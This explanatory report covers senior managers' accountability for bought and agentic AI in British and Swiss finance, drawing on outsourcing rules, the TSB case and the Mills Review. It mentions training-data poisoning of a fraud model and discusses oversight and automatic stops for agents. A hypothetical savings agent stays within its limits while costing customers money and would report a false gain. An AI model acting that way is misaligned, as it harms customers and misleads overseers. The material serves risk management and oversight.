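FINMA's circular covers banks, insurers and certain other institutions, such as fund management companies. It applies when a supplier performs all or part of a significant function independently and on a lasting basis. The institution must list the function in an inventory, check the supplier's abilities before signing, and monitor the work afterwards. The contract must let the institution, its audit firm and FINMA inspect what the supplier does. The institution must also be able to take the function back or move it to another supplier in an orderly way. It is as responsible to FINMA as if it did the work itself.

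The circular also prohibits institutions from outsourcing decisions to start or end a client relationship. A bank can buy a risk score and apply its own threshold to it. It would struggle to justify letting a supplier's model score and reject account applicants under criteria that nobody at the bank had set.

SYSC 8 has similar requirements for critical or important functions, meaning those whose failure would seriously damage the firm's compliance, finances or continuity. The firm must choose a capable supplier, keep enough expertise to supervise it, and be able to end the contract without harming customers. The expertise requirement is demanding for AI, because a lender that outsources credit scoring and loses its last data scientist may have nobody who can judge the supplier's answers. Insurers follow separate but comparable provisions.

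Under SS2/21, a firm should notify the PRA before it enters into a material outsourcing arrangement, secure rights to audit the supplier, and have an exit plan that would work even if the supplier collapsed. A plan to move to another model within six months is of little use if the supplier could fail without warning.

Neither country has rewritten these rules for AI, but related requirements have tightened:

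- Since 31 March 2025, British banks, insurers and other firms under the operational resilience rules have had to keep their important services within set limits on disruption, even when the disruption starts at a supplier.
- Since 1 January 2026, FINMA's comparable requirements for Swiss banks, in circular 2023/1, have applied in full.
- From 2027, British firms will have to give the regulators more detail about the third parties they rely on, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. When the regulators proposed this in December 2024, they wanted the reports to include material purchases as well as outsourcing, which would bring in many bought models.

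The FCA has not added expectations of its own. In April 2026 it published what it had learned from about 140 firms the year before, and said that judging whether a supplier's use of AI fits their own risk framework was a "challenge" for them, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026).

### What FINMA found about purchased AI

In Guidance 08/2024, FINMA observed that Swiss institutions sometimes struggled to tell whether a product they had bought contained AI, which data and methods it used, and whether anyone had examined it carefully enough.

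This can easily happen even if the firm was not negligent when it bought the software. A bank may have bought a document management system in 2021, when it contained no AI. Three years later the supplier adds a language model that summarises clients' letters, and mentions it in the release notes. The bank's staff start to rely on the summaries, although nobody has added the system to the AI inventory or tested it. A contract that obliges the supplier to announce such additions would help, as would asking existing suppliers about them once a year.

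FINMA also warned that institutions often cannot influence the data behind a purchased product and know nothing about it. The data may be unsuitable, for instance if a supplier trained a credit model on American borrowers and sells it in Basel. Somebody may also have deliberately manipulated the data without the institution knowing. For example, an attacker could add false examples to the training data to make a fraud model ignore a certain kind of payment. Ordinary tests would probably not reveal this, because they would not include such payments.

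When institutions outsourced AI, FINMA assessed whether they had added tests and controls, agreed contract clauses on responsibilities and liability, and made sure the supplier had the necessary skills and experience.

The additional tests matter most, because the institution can run them regardless of what the supplier tells it. A supplier's test can show that a model works on the supplier's data, but a bank in Basel needs to know how it works on applicants there. References from similar clients, the qualifications of the people who maintain the model and a record of past incidents are better evidence of the supplier's competence than a sales presentation.

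Contract clauses can settle who must correct an error, how quickly, and who pays, but they seldom cover the whole loss. If a supplier charges a bank 60,000 francs a year, limits its liability to one year's fees, and its model causes a loss of 2 million francs, the bank can recover only 3% of that loss. Even a generous clause only compensates the bank and has no effect on its responsibility to FINMA.

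FINMA wrote this list about outsourcing, while its remarks on unknown AI and unknown data concern purchased products generally. An institution that has only bought software would still be wise to treat the list as applying to it, because FINMA intended the guidance to help institutions manage the risks of "internal and external AI applications", and a bank can hardly manage the risks of a bought model without testing it.

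### The TSB migration

The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) to Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, gives the fullest British account of a senior manager's duties when relying on a supplier, although the case did not involve AI.

TSB, a retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, split from Lloyds in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computer systems. It could have done so until 2024, but after the Spanish bank Sabadell took it over in 2015, TSB decided to move to a new British version of Sabadell's platform. Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, together called SABIS, were to design, build, test and run it.

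Abarca led SABIS's Spanish company before he joined TSB in October 2015. At TSB he held the SMF18 function and was responsible for information technology, the migration and the relationship with SABIS. He and another senior manager shared responsibility for TSB's compliance with the PRA's outsourcing rules.

SABIS in turn relied on 85 subcontractors, 11 of which supplied critical or important functions. TSB had no contracts with them for this work, so it depended on SABIS to supervise them. In October 2017 the chief risk officer reported to the board a concern that TSB still could not understand its exposure to the services of SABIS and its subcontractors. The same month, a report that Abarca helped write described faults in the few services that had already moved, such as the mobile app and cash machines. Some faults came from defects that testing had missed, and recovery had been too slow.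 TSB did not formally reassess whether SABIS could manage the remaining services.

The migration was also late. TSB had planned it for November 2017, and Abarca was instrumental in postponing it. The new plan soon fell behind too. In January 2018 TSB's risk department warned that a move in April would depart from three of the principles the bank had adopted to make the migration safer.

On 5 April 2018 SABIS wrote to Abarca about its readiness. It said that a few tests remained but that it felt comfortable they would reveal no cause for concern. It also said that three of the four subcontractors it considered critical had confirmed their readiness in writing, having been asked only the day before. The fourth confirmation arrived on 10 April, as TSB's board met to decide whether to give up its option of a copy of the Lloyds platform. All but one of the four confirmations mentioned unfinished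 tasks or tests.

SABIS completed its outstanding tests on 17 April. Abarca did not ask it for an updated letter or for new confirmations from the subcontractors. That day he gave the board his own written assurance. Its paragraph on SABIS ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board's papers, which included a 972-page memorandum, did not contain SABIS's letter.

TSB migrated over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data moved successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches had problems. TSB could not practically return to the old platform. According to the PRA, the disruption affected 1.9 million customers and took TSB at least eight months to resolve. TSB paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*, and the FCA and the PRA together fined the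 bank £48.65 million.

### Why the PRA fined Abarca

The PRA concluded that Abarca had breached its Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2 by not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB complied with the PRA's outsourcing rules. It found three failings. He did not ensure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS's ability and capacity as problems appeared. He did not obtain sufficient assurance about the work SABIS and its critical subcontractors had completed, or about how SABIS controlled those subcontractors. He also gave too little thought to whether he could rely on SABIS's letter without further investigation.

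The PRA criticised the letter because it consisted partly of "forward looking statements of good intention or expectations" rather than facts about completed work. Abarca knew that the subcontractors had given SABIS confirmations, but he did not check whether SABIS had examined them critically. He also could not rely on the subcontractors' contracts meeting the outsourcing rules, because a firm's actual supervision has to meet the standards in its contracts.

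The PRA based the fine on Abarca's income from TSB in the 2017–18 tax year, which was £777,356.86. It took 15% of this to reflect the seriousness of the breach, which gave £116,600. He had gained nothing from the breach that the PRA could take away. The PRA did not lower the figure for his cooperation and clean record, and it saw no need to raise it as a deterrent. A 30% discount for settling early brought the fine to £81,620. The PRA did not find that he had acted deliberately, recklessly or dishonestly.

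Doyle Clayton's *PRA fines the former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank* describes the fine as the PRA's first action for a breach of the additional conduct rules for senior managers. The case is a valuable guide to the PRA's thinking but a limited precedent, because Abarca settled and no tribunal tested whether his reliance on SABIS fell outside the range of reasonable responses.

### What carries over to a model supplier's assurances

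The PRA's distinction between expectations and facts applies to AI. A supplier that writes "We are confident that our model treats all applicants fairly" is stating an expectation. It states a fact if it reports that it ran version 4.2 on 6,000 old applications on 3 March and gives the numbers of women and men the model refused. A bank can question that report, ask for the underlying data and repeat the test.

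The PRA's reasoning about subcontractors also applies to AI. Many companies that sell AI to banks build their products on a large developer's model. If such a company tells a bank that its product doesn't leak personal data, it may only be repeating the developer's assurance. The senior manager should ask whether the company tested this itself. Early faults in a supplier's AI deserve the same attention as TSB's troubles with its mobile app. If a supplier's chatbot has given wrong answers about savings accounts, the bank should reassess the supplier before letting the chatbot answer questions about mortgages.

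The PRA also applies its outsourcing rules to suppliers within a firm's own group, so the British subsidiary of a foreign bank needs its own evidence that a model from head office works for British customers.

Other parts of the case fit AI less well. SABIS belonged to TSB's group and was building the platform for TSB, so Abarca could probably have got more evidence by asking for it. A small lender has no such influence over a developer with millions of customers. A manager who asks for test results and is refused has not failed in the way Abarca did. But the refusal is a reason for caution, and if the manager goes ahead, the bank needs evidence from somewhere else.

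"Ready" also had a clearer meaning for TSB's platform than it has for a lending model. Engineers could check whether the platform handled the expected number of customers and whether they had finished the planned tests. Testing can't remove every error from a lending model, so the bank, not its supplier, has to decide how many errors of each kind to accept.

In one respect, a manager who buys AI has an easier task than TSB's managers had. TSB moved most of its business in a single weekend and could not go back. A bank can usually test a new model on old files, then give it 1% of live cases, and return to the previous method if the results are poor. Because evidence is this easy to gather, relying on a supplier's letter is harder to justify.

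The legal basis could also differ, because the PRA tied Abarca's breach to its outsourcing rules, which may not apply if a bank has only bought software. The PRA would then need to show that the bank broke another requirement. This is unlikely to protect many managers, because the general duty to act with due skill, care and diligence, which the PRA fined TSB for breaching, applies to purchases too.

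### A model that changes without notice

The hardest product to control is a general-purpose model that the supplier changes without warning and won't let customers inspect. Suppose a British insurer uses such a model to read letters about accidents and send any that mention an injury to a specialist team. If the model misses an injury, the claim goes to a team that handles only property damage, and the injured person waits. The supplier offers no test results, list of changes or right to audit. The senior manager in charge of claims still has five options.

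The insurer can detect changes in the model without the supplier's help by running it every morning on 400 old letters for which the insurer knows the right answer. Suppose the model usually misreads about 12 of them, or 3%, and one morning misreads 28. If its error rate were still 3%, it would misread that many less than once in 10,000 mornings, so something has almost certainly changed.

The test can miss a fault that affects only a few letters. If 8 of the 400 letters are handwritten, the model could start misreading half of them and add at most four errors, which would be hard to notice. Older customers may send more of the handwritten letters, so the insurer should test a larger batch of these separately. A morning test also won't detect a change made at ten o'clock until the next day. By then, an insurer that receives 1,000 letters a day would have processed most of that number with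 the altered model.

**Fixing the version.** Some suppliers let customers stay on a dated version of a model until they withdraw it. An insurer using such a version should ask for enough notice of its withdrawal to test the replacement beside it. If the supplier offers no fixed version, the insurer could choose another supplier, or a model that it can download and run itself. A downloaded model stays the same until the insurer changes it, but the insurer has to secure and maintain it. A fixed version also keeps its faults, including any that the supplier has corrected in newer versions.

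The insurer can limit what it uses the model for. It can let the model suggest where a letter should go, while a simple search for words such as "hospital" or "injured" sends doubtful letters to an employee. It can also keep the model out of decisions where mistakes are hard to reverse, such as refusing a claim. These limits work best when ordinary software enforces them. An instruction in the prompt is weaker because the next version of the model may follow it less reliably.

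**The firm should keep a fallback.** In this example, employees could sort the letters by hand for a few days if enough of them still know how. A second AI supplier is a weaker fallback than it seems if both suppliers build on the same developer's model or run on the same cloud service. This may not be clear from the contract, so the insurer has to ask both suppliers which companies they depend on.

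**The manager can decline to use the model.** With the other measures in place, sorting post is probably an acceptable use of this model, but deciding on its own whether to pay for someone's medical treatment is not. The insurer couldn't explain a refusal to pay, couldn't know whether earlier tests still applied, and might not discover a mistake before it had harmed the patient. A manager who can't get enough evidence for a particular use, and can't limit the damage from errors, should refuse that use even if competitors accept it.

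The manager should record which of these options the insurer considered and why it chose the ones it did. WilmerHale sees a risk of enforcement where firms cannot produce evidence that they tested, validated or oversaw a third party's model. This evidence is more important when the supplier discloses little about its model, because the insurer will have little else to show.

### Overreliance on AI providers

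According to Insurance Post, the FCA warned in October 2026 of "overreliance" on AI providers. This can mean that a firm believes a provider's assurances too readily or that it becomes unable to manage without the provider. The Bank of England and FCA survey, published a week later, suggests that both are common.

Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of their third-party AI systems, and 81% relied mainly on assurances from suppliers, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report on the survey. If both percentages refer to the same firms, at least 5% gave both answers and must have got their understanding largely from their suppliers. No bank can check everything it buys, so relying on assurances isn't wrong in itself. But DIGIT reports that only around half of the firms that completed the full survey carried out ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their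 AI systems, while 94% had firm-wide policies, principles or standards. Many firms therefore seem to trust their suppliers without checking the results.

Among respondents, 34% said limited transparency was a major constraint on their use of third-party AI, and 40% said the same of information security and operational resilience.

The survey also found that the three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. This figure counts relationships rather than how much work runs through them, but it means that a faulty update at one provider could disrupt many firms at once. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* notes that a cloud infrastructure failure affected numerous financial firms in October 2025.

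More testing of a supplier's model reduces misplaced trust in it, but not the bank's dependence on the supplier. A bank could know exactly how well the model works and still have no way to process loans when the supplier's service stops. A fallback helps with that, but a bank that switches between two untested models still has no good basis for trusting either. The senior manager needs to deal with both problems. Even then, one bank's precautions can't prevent a failure at a provider that hundreds of firms use.

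### The regime for critical third parties

Britain created a separate regime for that risk in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. The Treasury can designate a supplier to the financial sector as "critical". The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA can then make and enforce rules for the supplier, demand information from it and investigate it (HM Treasury, 2024). Without designation, the regulators mostly have to act through the firms that use the supplier.

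The regulators' rules came into force on 1 January 2025, according to Katten's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*, but they applied to no one for more than 18 months because the Treasury had not designated any third parties. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. In April, according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026), the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, complained that the powers were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable".

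The Treasury announced the first designations of critical third parties on 10 July 2026, and they took effect on 13 July. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names four companies, which belong to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. By then, the European Union had designated 19 technology providers under its own regime, according to Linklaters.

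As of December 2026, the British list includes cloud providers but no company that mainly develops AI models. Google and Microsoft also sell AI models, but the Treasury designated companies in their groups as providers of cloud and technology services, so a bank shouldn't assume that the regulators have examined a particular model it buys from them. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026), the Treasury Committee welcomed the designations and said that the government might have to consider specific AI firms as their use in finance grows.

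Designated companies must follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares to the high-level principles for regulated firms. They must also assess themselves, test how they would cope with severe disruption, and report incidents in stages to the regulators and affected firms, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. The regulators can order a review by an outside expert.

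Switzerland has no comparable list of designated suppliers. If a bank outsources a significant function, the Banking Act lets FINMA demand information from the supplier and inspect it, but this power follows from the individual bank's decision to outsource.

Designation does not relieve a British firm of its own duties, as Compare the Cloud also stresses. The regime protects the stability of the financial system against failures at a major supplier, but it doesn't establish that the supplier's product suits a particular bank. For example, a cloud service could run without interruption while a lending model on it wrongly refused every self-employed applicant. The regulators would have no reason to act against the cloud provider, and the head of lending would still have to explain the refusals.

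The regime may leave managers with fewer excuses, because firms should learn more about incidents at designated suppliers. If a cloud provider tells a bank that a fault has corrupted some of the data its lending model uses, the head of lending can't later claim that nobody at the bank knew.

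## AI that acts with little human involvement

A lending model produces one result for each applicant, and the bank decides in advance what to do with it. An AI agent instead plans its own steps towards a goal, uses other software to carry them out and changes the plan as it goes. If a bank told an agent to clear a backlog of complaints, the agent might read the files, look up payments, draft replies and pay small refunds without an employee choosing any of those steps.

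British firms still give agents little freedom. In the October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 46% of the firms that completed the full questionnaire had agents that act within predefined rules, according to DIGIT, and 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that start and finish actions with limited human involvement at the time. Agents for office work and coding were the most common. Agents communicated automatically with customers at 16% of firms, a share that would rise to 34% if firms carry out their plans.

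The problem of control may extend beyond the 2% to many of the 46%, because an agent that follows predefined rules can also make thousands of decisions that nobody examines.

### The Mills Review

The FCA's Board asked Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. The FCA invited evidence from 26 January to 24 February 2026 and published his report on 6 July (FCA, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, 2026).

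*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) drew on 140 written submissions, meetings in Britain and abroad, eight focus groups, and an April survey of 5,026 adults with bank accounts. In the survey, 20% said they were likely to use AI that acts on its own within preset goals, which the FCA equates to 11 million people, but 67% worried about a lack of protection if something went wrong. The review is good evidence of what firms and consumers expect. It is weaker evidence of whether managers can control autonomous systems, because few firms had any to report on.

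Mills classifies uses of AI by what they leave for a person to do. He then assesses how well Britain's rules on senior managers work at each stage:

| Person's role | What the AI does | One of Mills's examples | How well the rules work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request | An analyst asks for a summary of a customer's identity file | Effectively |
| Collaborator | Plans and works with the person | An investigator and the AI build a money-laundering case together | Effectively |
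| Consultant | Recommends, and the person decides | The AI recommends business loans, and underwriters guide difficult cases | Effectively, though people may need to challenge the AI's output |
| Approver | Prepares an action for the person to authorise | The AI drafts a report of suspicious activity, and an analyst approves filing it | Accountability remains clear, but oversight is harder |
| Observer | Acts within set limits while the person monitors | The AI resolves customers' requests from start to finish, and staff review quality and complaints | Accountability remains clear but is harder to exercise, and human control is hard to prove |

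Mills associates the approver stage with "increasing complexity" and uses "pressure point" only for the observer stage. He doesn't conclude that accountability lapses at either stage. The difficulty is proving that somebody exercised control. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* highlights his statement that firms and individuals "remain accountable for outcomes" even when they don't directly control how a model behaves or changes.

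He also separates autonomy from automation. If a bank that already refuses loans automatically replaces its scorecard with AI, nobody's role changes, so he sees little increase in autonomy. But no employee reviews the refusals under either system. Part of the problem he expects at the observer stage therefore already exists in ordinary credit scoring, where banks rely on testing and monitoring instead of a person's approval. An agent is harder to test because it chooses its own steps, and a bank can't list them all beforehand.

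In several of his examples, the customer approves or observes what the AI does. An agent might switch a customer's savings to another bank, with the customer authorising each step. This gives the customer some control, but a senior manager can't treat it as the bank's own check. The customer may know less about the product than anyone at the bank, and has no duty to find the bank's mistakes.

Agents are likely to take on longer jobs as models improve. Mills cites research by the evaluator METR on software tasks that leading models could finish alone about half the time. The time a person would need for such tasks rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That success rate would be too low for payments, but firms can give an agent a long task if they can reliably check the result.

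### Guidance on reasonable steps

Mills recommends that the FCA monitor the move towards autonomous AI and clarify how its existing rules apply, including how senior managers can show that they took reasonable steps, the standard on which their personal liability depends. No firm told him that the accountability model should change, but many were working out how to comply with it as they automated more.

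He thinks that, without guidance, opaque models that drift over time could leave the regulator unable to identify who was responsible in practice, or leave the responsible person unable to exercise "meaningful human control". He wants firms to be able to show how they monitor a system's behaviour, keep testing it in use, detect when it leaves its expected bounds and respond. More explainable models and better testing tools might later make this easier.

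He recommends what the FCA should clarify but doesn't propose answers. A head of savings would learn from his recommendation that testing must continue after launch, which was already fairly clear, but not how quickly a person must be able to stop an agent. Ashley Alder, the FCA's chair, welcomed the review and said that relying on the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime had been critical to keeping pace with change.

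A commentator at the law firm Stephenson Harwood doubts that guidance will be enough and expects the framework to need "a more radical adaptation". This seems too pessimistic about a single firm's agents, because a manager who knows what the FCA expects can usually limit and test them. The argument is more persuasive for agents at different firms that affect each other, because a manager can't see what happens inside another bank, even with guidance.

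### The FCA's statement of November 2026

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November 2026, sets out what the regulator expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that offer AI agents. It continues the position of Jessica Rusu, then a senior FCA official, who said a year earlier in The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) that the FCA would use the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty to hold bosses responsible.

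A regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether they build an AI agent or buy it. Albu (2026) writes in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the firm must also be able to show that it understands how much autonomy the agent has, what risks it creates, and which controls it needs "in real time and in stress situations".

Real-time control is the most demanding kind of oversight. Suppose an AI agent can make 50 transfers a second. A manager who receives a report every evening could learn of a fault after hundreds of thousands of transfers, and even an employee who notices it after a minute would be 3,000 transfers late. The bank therefore needs software that stops the agent automatically, for instance when transfers exceed twice the normal number. The senior manager is responsible for making sure that somebody has chosen a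 sensible trigger, tested it, and decided who may restart the agent.

Firms must also prepare for customers who use their own AI agents. Albu reports that firms should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help. They should also consider whether to accept payment instructions from an agent, and what liability this could create. For example, a customer's agent might ask a bank to close a fixed-term savings account early. The bank would need to know whether the customer had authorised this and been told about the charge for closing early.

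Customers can consent by approving each transaction or by letting an agent act within preset limits, according to separate FCA guidance for consumers described in Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports the FCA's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. Preset limits save customers effort, but they protect only against dangers that somebody foresaw when setting them.

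Technology providers must check whether their agents' activities require authorisation, and calling themselves technology companies doesn't exempt them. Albu lists payment services, financial promotions, some information services, credit broking and financial advice among the activities that may require it. An app that explains how mortgages work may not need authorisation, but it could if the provider adds a function that finds a lender and submits an application. Providers therefore have to repeat the check as their products develop. The FCA also expects them to state clearly the limits of any financial information their models give, and to back those statements with safeguards.

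A provider that needed authorisation only for payment services would have no senior manager accountable under the SMCR for its AI agent's mistakes, because the regime does not cover payment institutions.

The FCA plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, technology providers and policymakers.

### What FINMA expects of autonomous systems

In December 2026, FINMA urged stronger governance, restricted access and monitoring for autonomous agents. Restricting access is the most concrete of these measures. An agent that can read account balances but has no permission to instruct payments can't send money to the wrong place, however badly it misinterprets its task.

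Swiss law doesn't yet require a bank to record which individual is accountable for an AI agent, so a bank would be sensible to decide this itself before giving the agent access to customers' money.

### Whether human approval works

Requiring a person to approve each action is the most obvious safeguard. Mills warns that human oversight weakens when reviewers have too much work, lack the right information or trust the AI too readily. In his view, having someone "in the loop" achieves little unless the firm specifies what the reviewer should do, what they see, when they can intervene, and how it records and escalates their objections.

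Experiments support his warning. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the other 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell less, from 82% to 46%.

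Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) describe a larger experiment for the European Commission's research centre in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. They had 1,400 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany make lending or hiring choices. Some received advice from a system that discriminated, others from one that the researchers had programmed to be fair. The participants were equally likely to follow either system's advice, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

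Even a careful approver who sees a single refused loan usually can't tell whether the AI system treats women worse than men, because the evidence is in the pattern across hundreds of loans. A bank can find that pattern by comparing refusal rates among similar applicants.

These were experiments rather than daily work in a bank, where an approver can lose a bonus or a job over a bad decision. The radiologists also encountered far more errors than most approvers would. People don't always defer to software. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when it forecast better than a person. An approver may therefore accept bad recommendations for months, then start rejecting good ones after an obvious failure.

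Time is a simpler limit on human review. Suppose one approver at a bank receives 400 recommendations a day. At one minute each, reviewing them takes 6 hours 40 minutes, nearly a full working day. A minute may be enough to confirm a change of address, but not to read a small company's accounts. At five minutes each, the work would take 33 hours 20 minutes, so the bank would need about five approvers.

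If 2% of the 400 recommendations an approver sees each day are wrong, that is eight errors a day. An approver who catches half of them still approves four a day, or about 1,000 in a year of 250 working days, and the bank's records would list each one as approved by a person.

In the same 6 hours 40 minutes, staff could spend ten minutes on each of 40 cases. The bank could choose those with the largest sums, the most vulnerable customers or the least reversible results, and let the agent complete the other 360. This works only if the bank can recognise the risky cases in advance, so staff would later check a random sample of the 360 to see whether the bank chose correctly.

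A bank can also test how well its approvers catch errors. It might mix 20 recommendations that it knows to be wrong into a month's work and block them from being carried out. If an approver accepts 15 of them, the senior manager has good evidence that approval is a weak control. A manager who then changed nothing would find it hard to argue that they had taken reasonable steps.

### The responsibility gap

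The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines which learn from experience undermine the usual basis for blame. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to blame a person for harm only if they could control what caused it and foresee what would happen.
2. The behaviour of a learning machine depends partly on what it learns after its makers have finished with it.
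3. Neither the makers nor the operators can therefore fully control or predict that behaviour.
4. When such behaviour causes harm, it is unfair to blame any of them.

Society must then either give up such machines or accept harm for which nobody is responsible. Most of today's agents don't keep learning after launch in the way Matthias described, but the third point still applies to them because they choose their own steps and encounter situations their developers never tested.

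Blame depends largely on whether a person must foresee the particular event or only the kind of harm. Hardly anyone could be blamed for anything complicated if they had to foresee the particular event. We blame the owner of a dangerous dog who lets it run loose in a playground, even though the owner can't predict whom it will bite or when, because the kind of harm was foreseeable and a lead would have prevented it. Similarly, a bank can predict that an AI agent will make some double payments and set a limit on them, even though it can't predict which customers will be paid twice.

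The argument still holds where even the kind of harm was unforeseeable, or where somebody foresaw it but could not prevent it. Mills refers to the philosophical literature on responsibility gaps when he warns of a pressure point in accountability. He also notes a continuing debate about whether AI systems should have legal personality, which they currently lack. Legal personality would allow a customer to sue an AI agent, but the customer would recover nothing unless the agent owned money.

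### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish has the opposite worry. Part of a car's body crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that people can serve a similar purpose in automated systems, except that the person takes the damage and the technology escapes it. Her argument has four steps:

1. When an automated system fails, people look for a human who was close to the failure.
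2. That human often had little control over what the system did.
3. Blaming them leaves the reputation of the system and its designers intact.
4. The wrong person therefore suffers, and the fault that caused the failure may remain.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand, lost control. They made serious mistakes, but Elish points out that years of automation had left pilots with little practice for such a situation.

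In a bank, the employee who reviews 400 AI recommendations a day is the person most likely to be blamed unfairly for a bad payment. The record contains their name and the time they pressed "approve". Investigators may find it easier to blame them than to ask who decided that one minute was enough for each review.

The SMCR partly guards against blaming employees for AI errors they had little chance of catching, because it directs attention to the people who designed the work. A senior manager who gave one employee 400 cases a day would struggle to blame that employee for missing a few errors. But the regime could also leave the senior manager taking the blame for someone else's failure, such as that of a foreign supplier the FCA can't reach.

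A senior manager is in a stronger position than the pilots were. The pilots didn't choose their aircraft's automation and had minutes to respond, whereas a head of savings can usually test an agent for months and reject it if it fails. The manager's position is closer to the pilots' if headquarters imposes the agent, or if the board has refused the manager's requests for more staff or better controls. Written records of those requests would then be very important.

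### What a manager can still control

Both objections concern blame for what the system did. The best reply is that a senior manager is accountable instead for choosing to use the agent, setting its limits and monitoring it. These are human decisions, and British law already judges them by whether the manager took reasonable steps. Nobody needs to have predicted a particular action to judge whether the limits were sensible.

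This reply implies that no individual is to blame for some harm, because an AI agent can fail even when the manager responsible for it was careful. That seems acceptable, provided that the firm compensates customers where it broke a rule. Accidents also harm people at well-run hospitals, and we don't conclude that a doctor must always be guilty.

The reply is weaker in three situations. The first is when the manager had no real power to refuse the agent or change its limits. The second is when the harm comes from several firms' agents acting at once, because no manager controls the combination. The third is when the manager monitors the agent through the agent's own reports, which may be very little monitoring. Jaywing, a consultancy, points out that at the approver and observer stages the AI also produces the evidence that its decisions were fair.

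### A savings agent that stays within its limits

Suppose a British bank offers an agent that moves customers' savings to accounts that pay more interest. Each customer agrees to the same limits. The agent may move up to £5,000 at a time, no more than once a month, and only into British accounts with deposit protection. It must leave at least £2,000 in the customer's current account.

The agent compares the advertised rates and overlooks the charge for leaving an account early, which is 30 days' interest. A customer has £5,000 in an account that pays 4.0%. The agent moves the money at once to an account that pays 4.2%, two months later to one at 4.4%, and after another two months to one at 4.6%. The table compares the result with leaving the money where it was:

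| Period | Extra interest | Charge for moving |
|---|---|---|
| Months 1 and 2 | £1.67 | £16.44 |
| Months 3 and 4 | £3.33 | £17.26 |
| Months 5 and 6 | £5.00 | £18.08 |
| Total | £10.00 | £51.78 |

The customer is about £42 worse off after six months. If the agent does the same for 30,000 customers, they lose roughly £1.25 million in total, even though the agent has stayed within all its limits.

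The head of savings could not have predicted each transfer, but the charges were in the accounts' terms, and a trial on 100 customers' past savings would have revealed the problem. The limits covered the size, frequency and destination of transfers, but not their cost. The FCA could argue that the bank failed to avoid foreseeable harm, as the Consumer Duty requires. Customers had agreed to the limits, but that is hardly agreeing to lose money. In the view of the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the head of savings is also unlikely to avoid responsibility by pointing to colleagues in charge of technology or risk.

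The monitoring failed too. A monthly report that counted breaches of the limits would have shown zero every time. A report written by the agent would probably have repeated its mistake and shown a gain of £10 per customer. The bank should instead have compared actual balances with what customers would have had without the agent. After one month, that comparison would have shown an average loss of nearly £16, early enough to prevent the later transfers.

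Human approval would have been a slow substitute. At 400 a day, one person would take 75 working days to approve a round of 30,000 transfers, and would notice the charges only if the screen displayed them. If the bank then disciplined the approver for missing them, it would be using that person much as Elish describes.

In Switzerland, the missing limit on costs would count against the bank. As with the faulty mortgage model in Zurich, FINMA would more likely have the bank correct the agent than take action against an executive.

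Suppose the British bank corrects the calculation and later lets the agent put savings into a bond fund, which can fall in value. After bad economic news one afternoon, the agent sells £5,000 of the fund for each of the 30,000 customers. Each sale is within the customer's limit, but the sales total £150 million and push down the price. The head of savings could have foreseen this by multiplying £5,000 by 30,000, and should have set a limit for the bank as a whole.

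A limit of £20 million a day would solve the bank's own part of the problem, but similar agents at ten banks with similar limits could still sell £200 million in one afternoon. If the price falls by 3%, a customer with £5,000 in the fund loses £150, even though every agent stayed within its limits. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee considered this kind of danger in November 2026, when it examined how markets might behave if many agents respond to similar information.

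After that warning, a manager can't call such an event unimaginable. They can keep the agent out of funds that are hard to sell, test it against a sudden fall in prices and explain the risk to customers, but they can't see other banks' orders or make those banks' agents wait. Selling more slowly would put less pressure on the price, but it might leave the bank's own customers with larger losses if other agents sold first.

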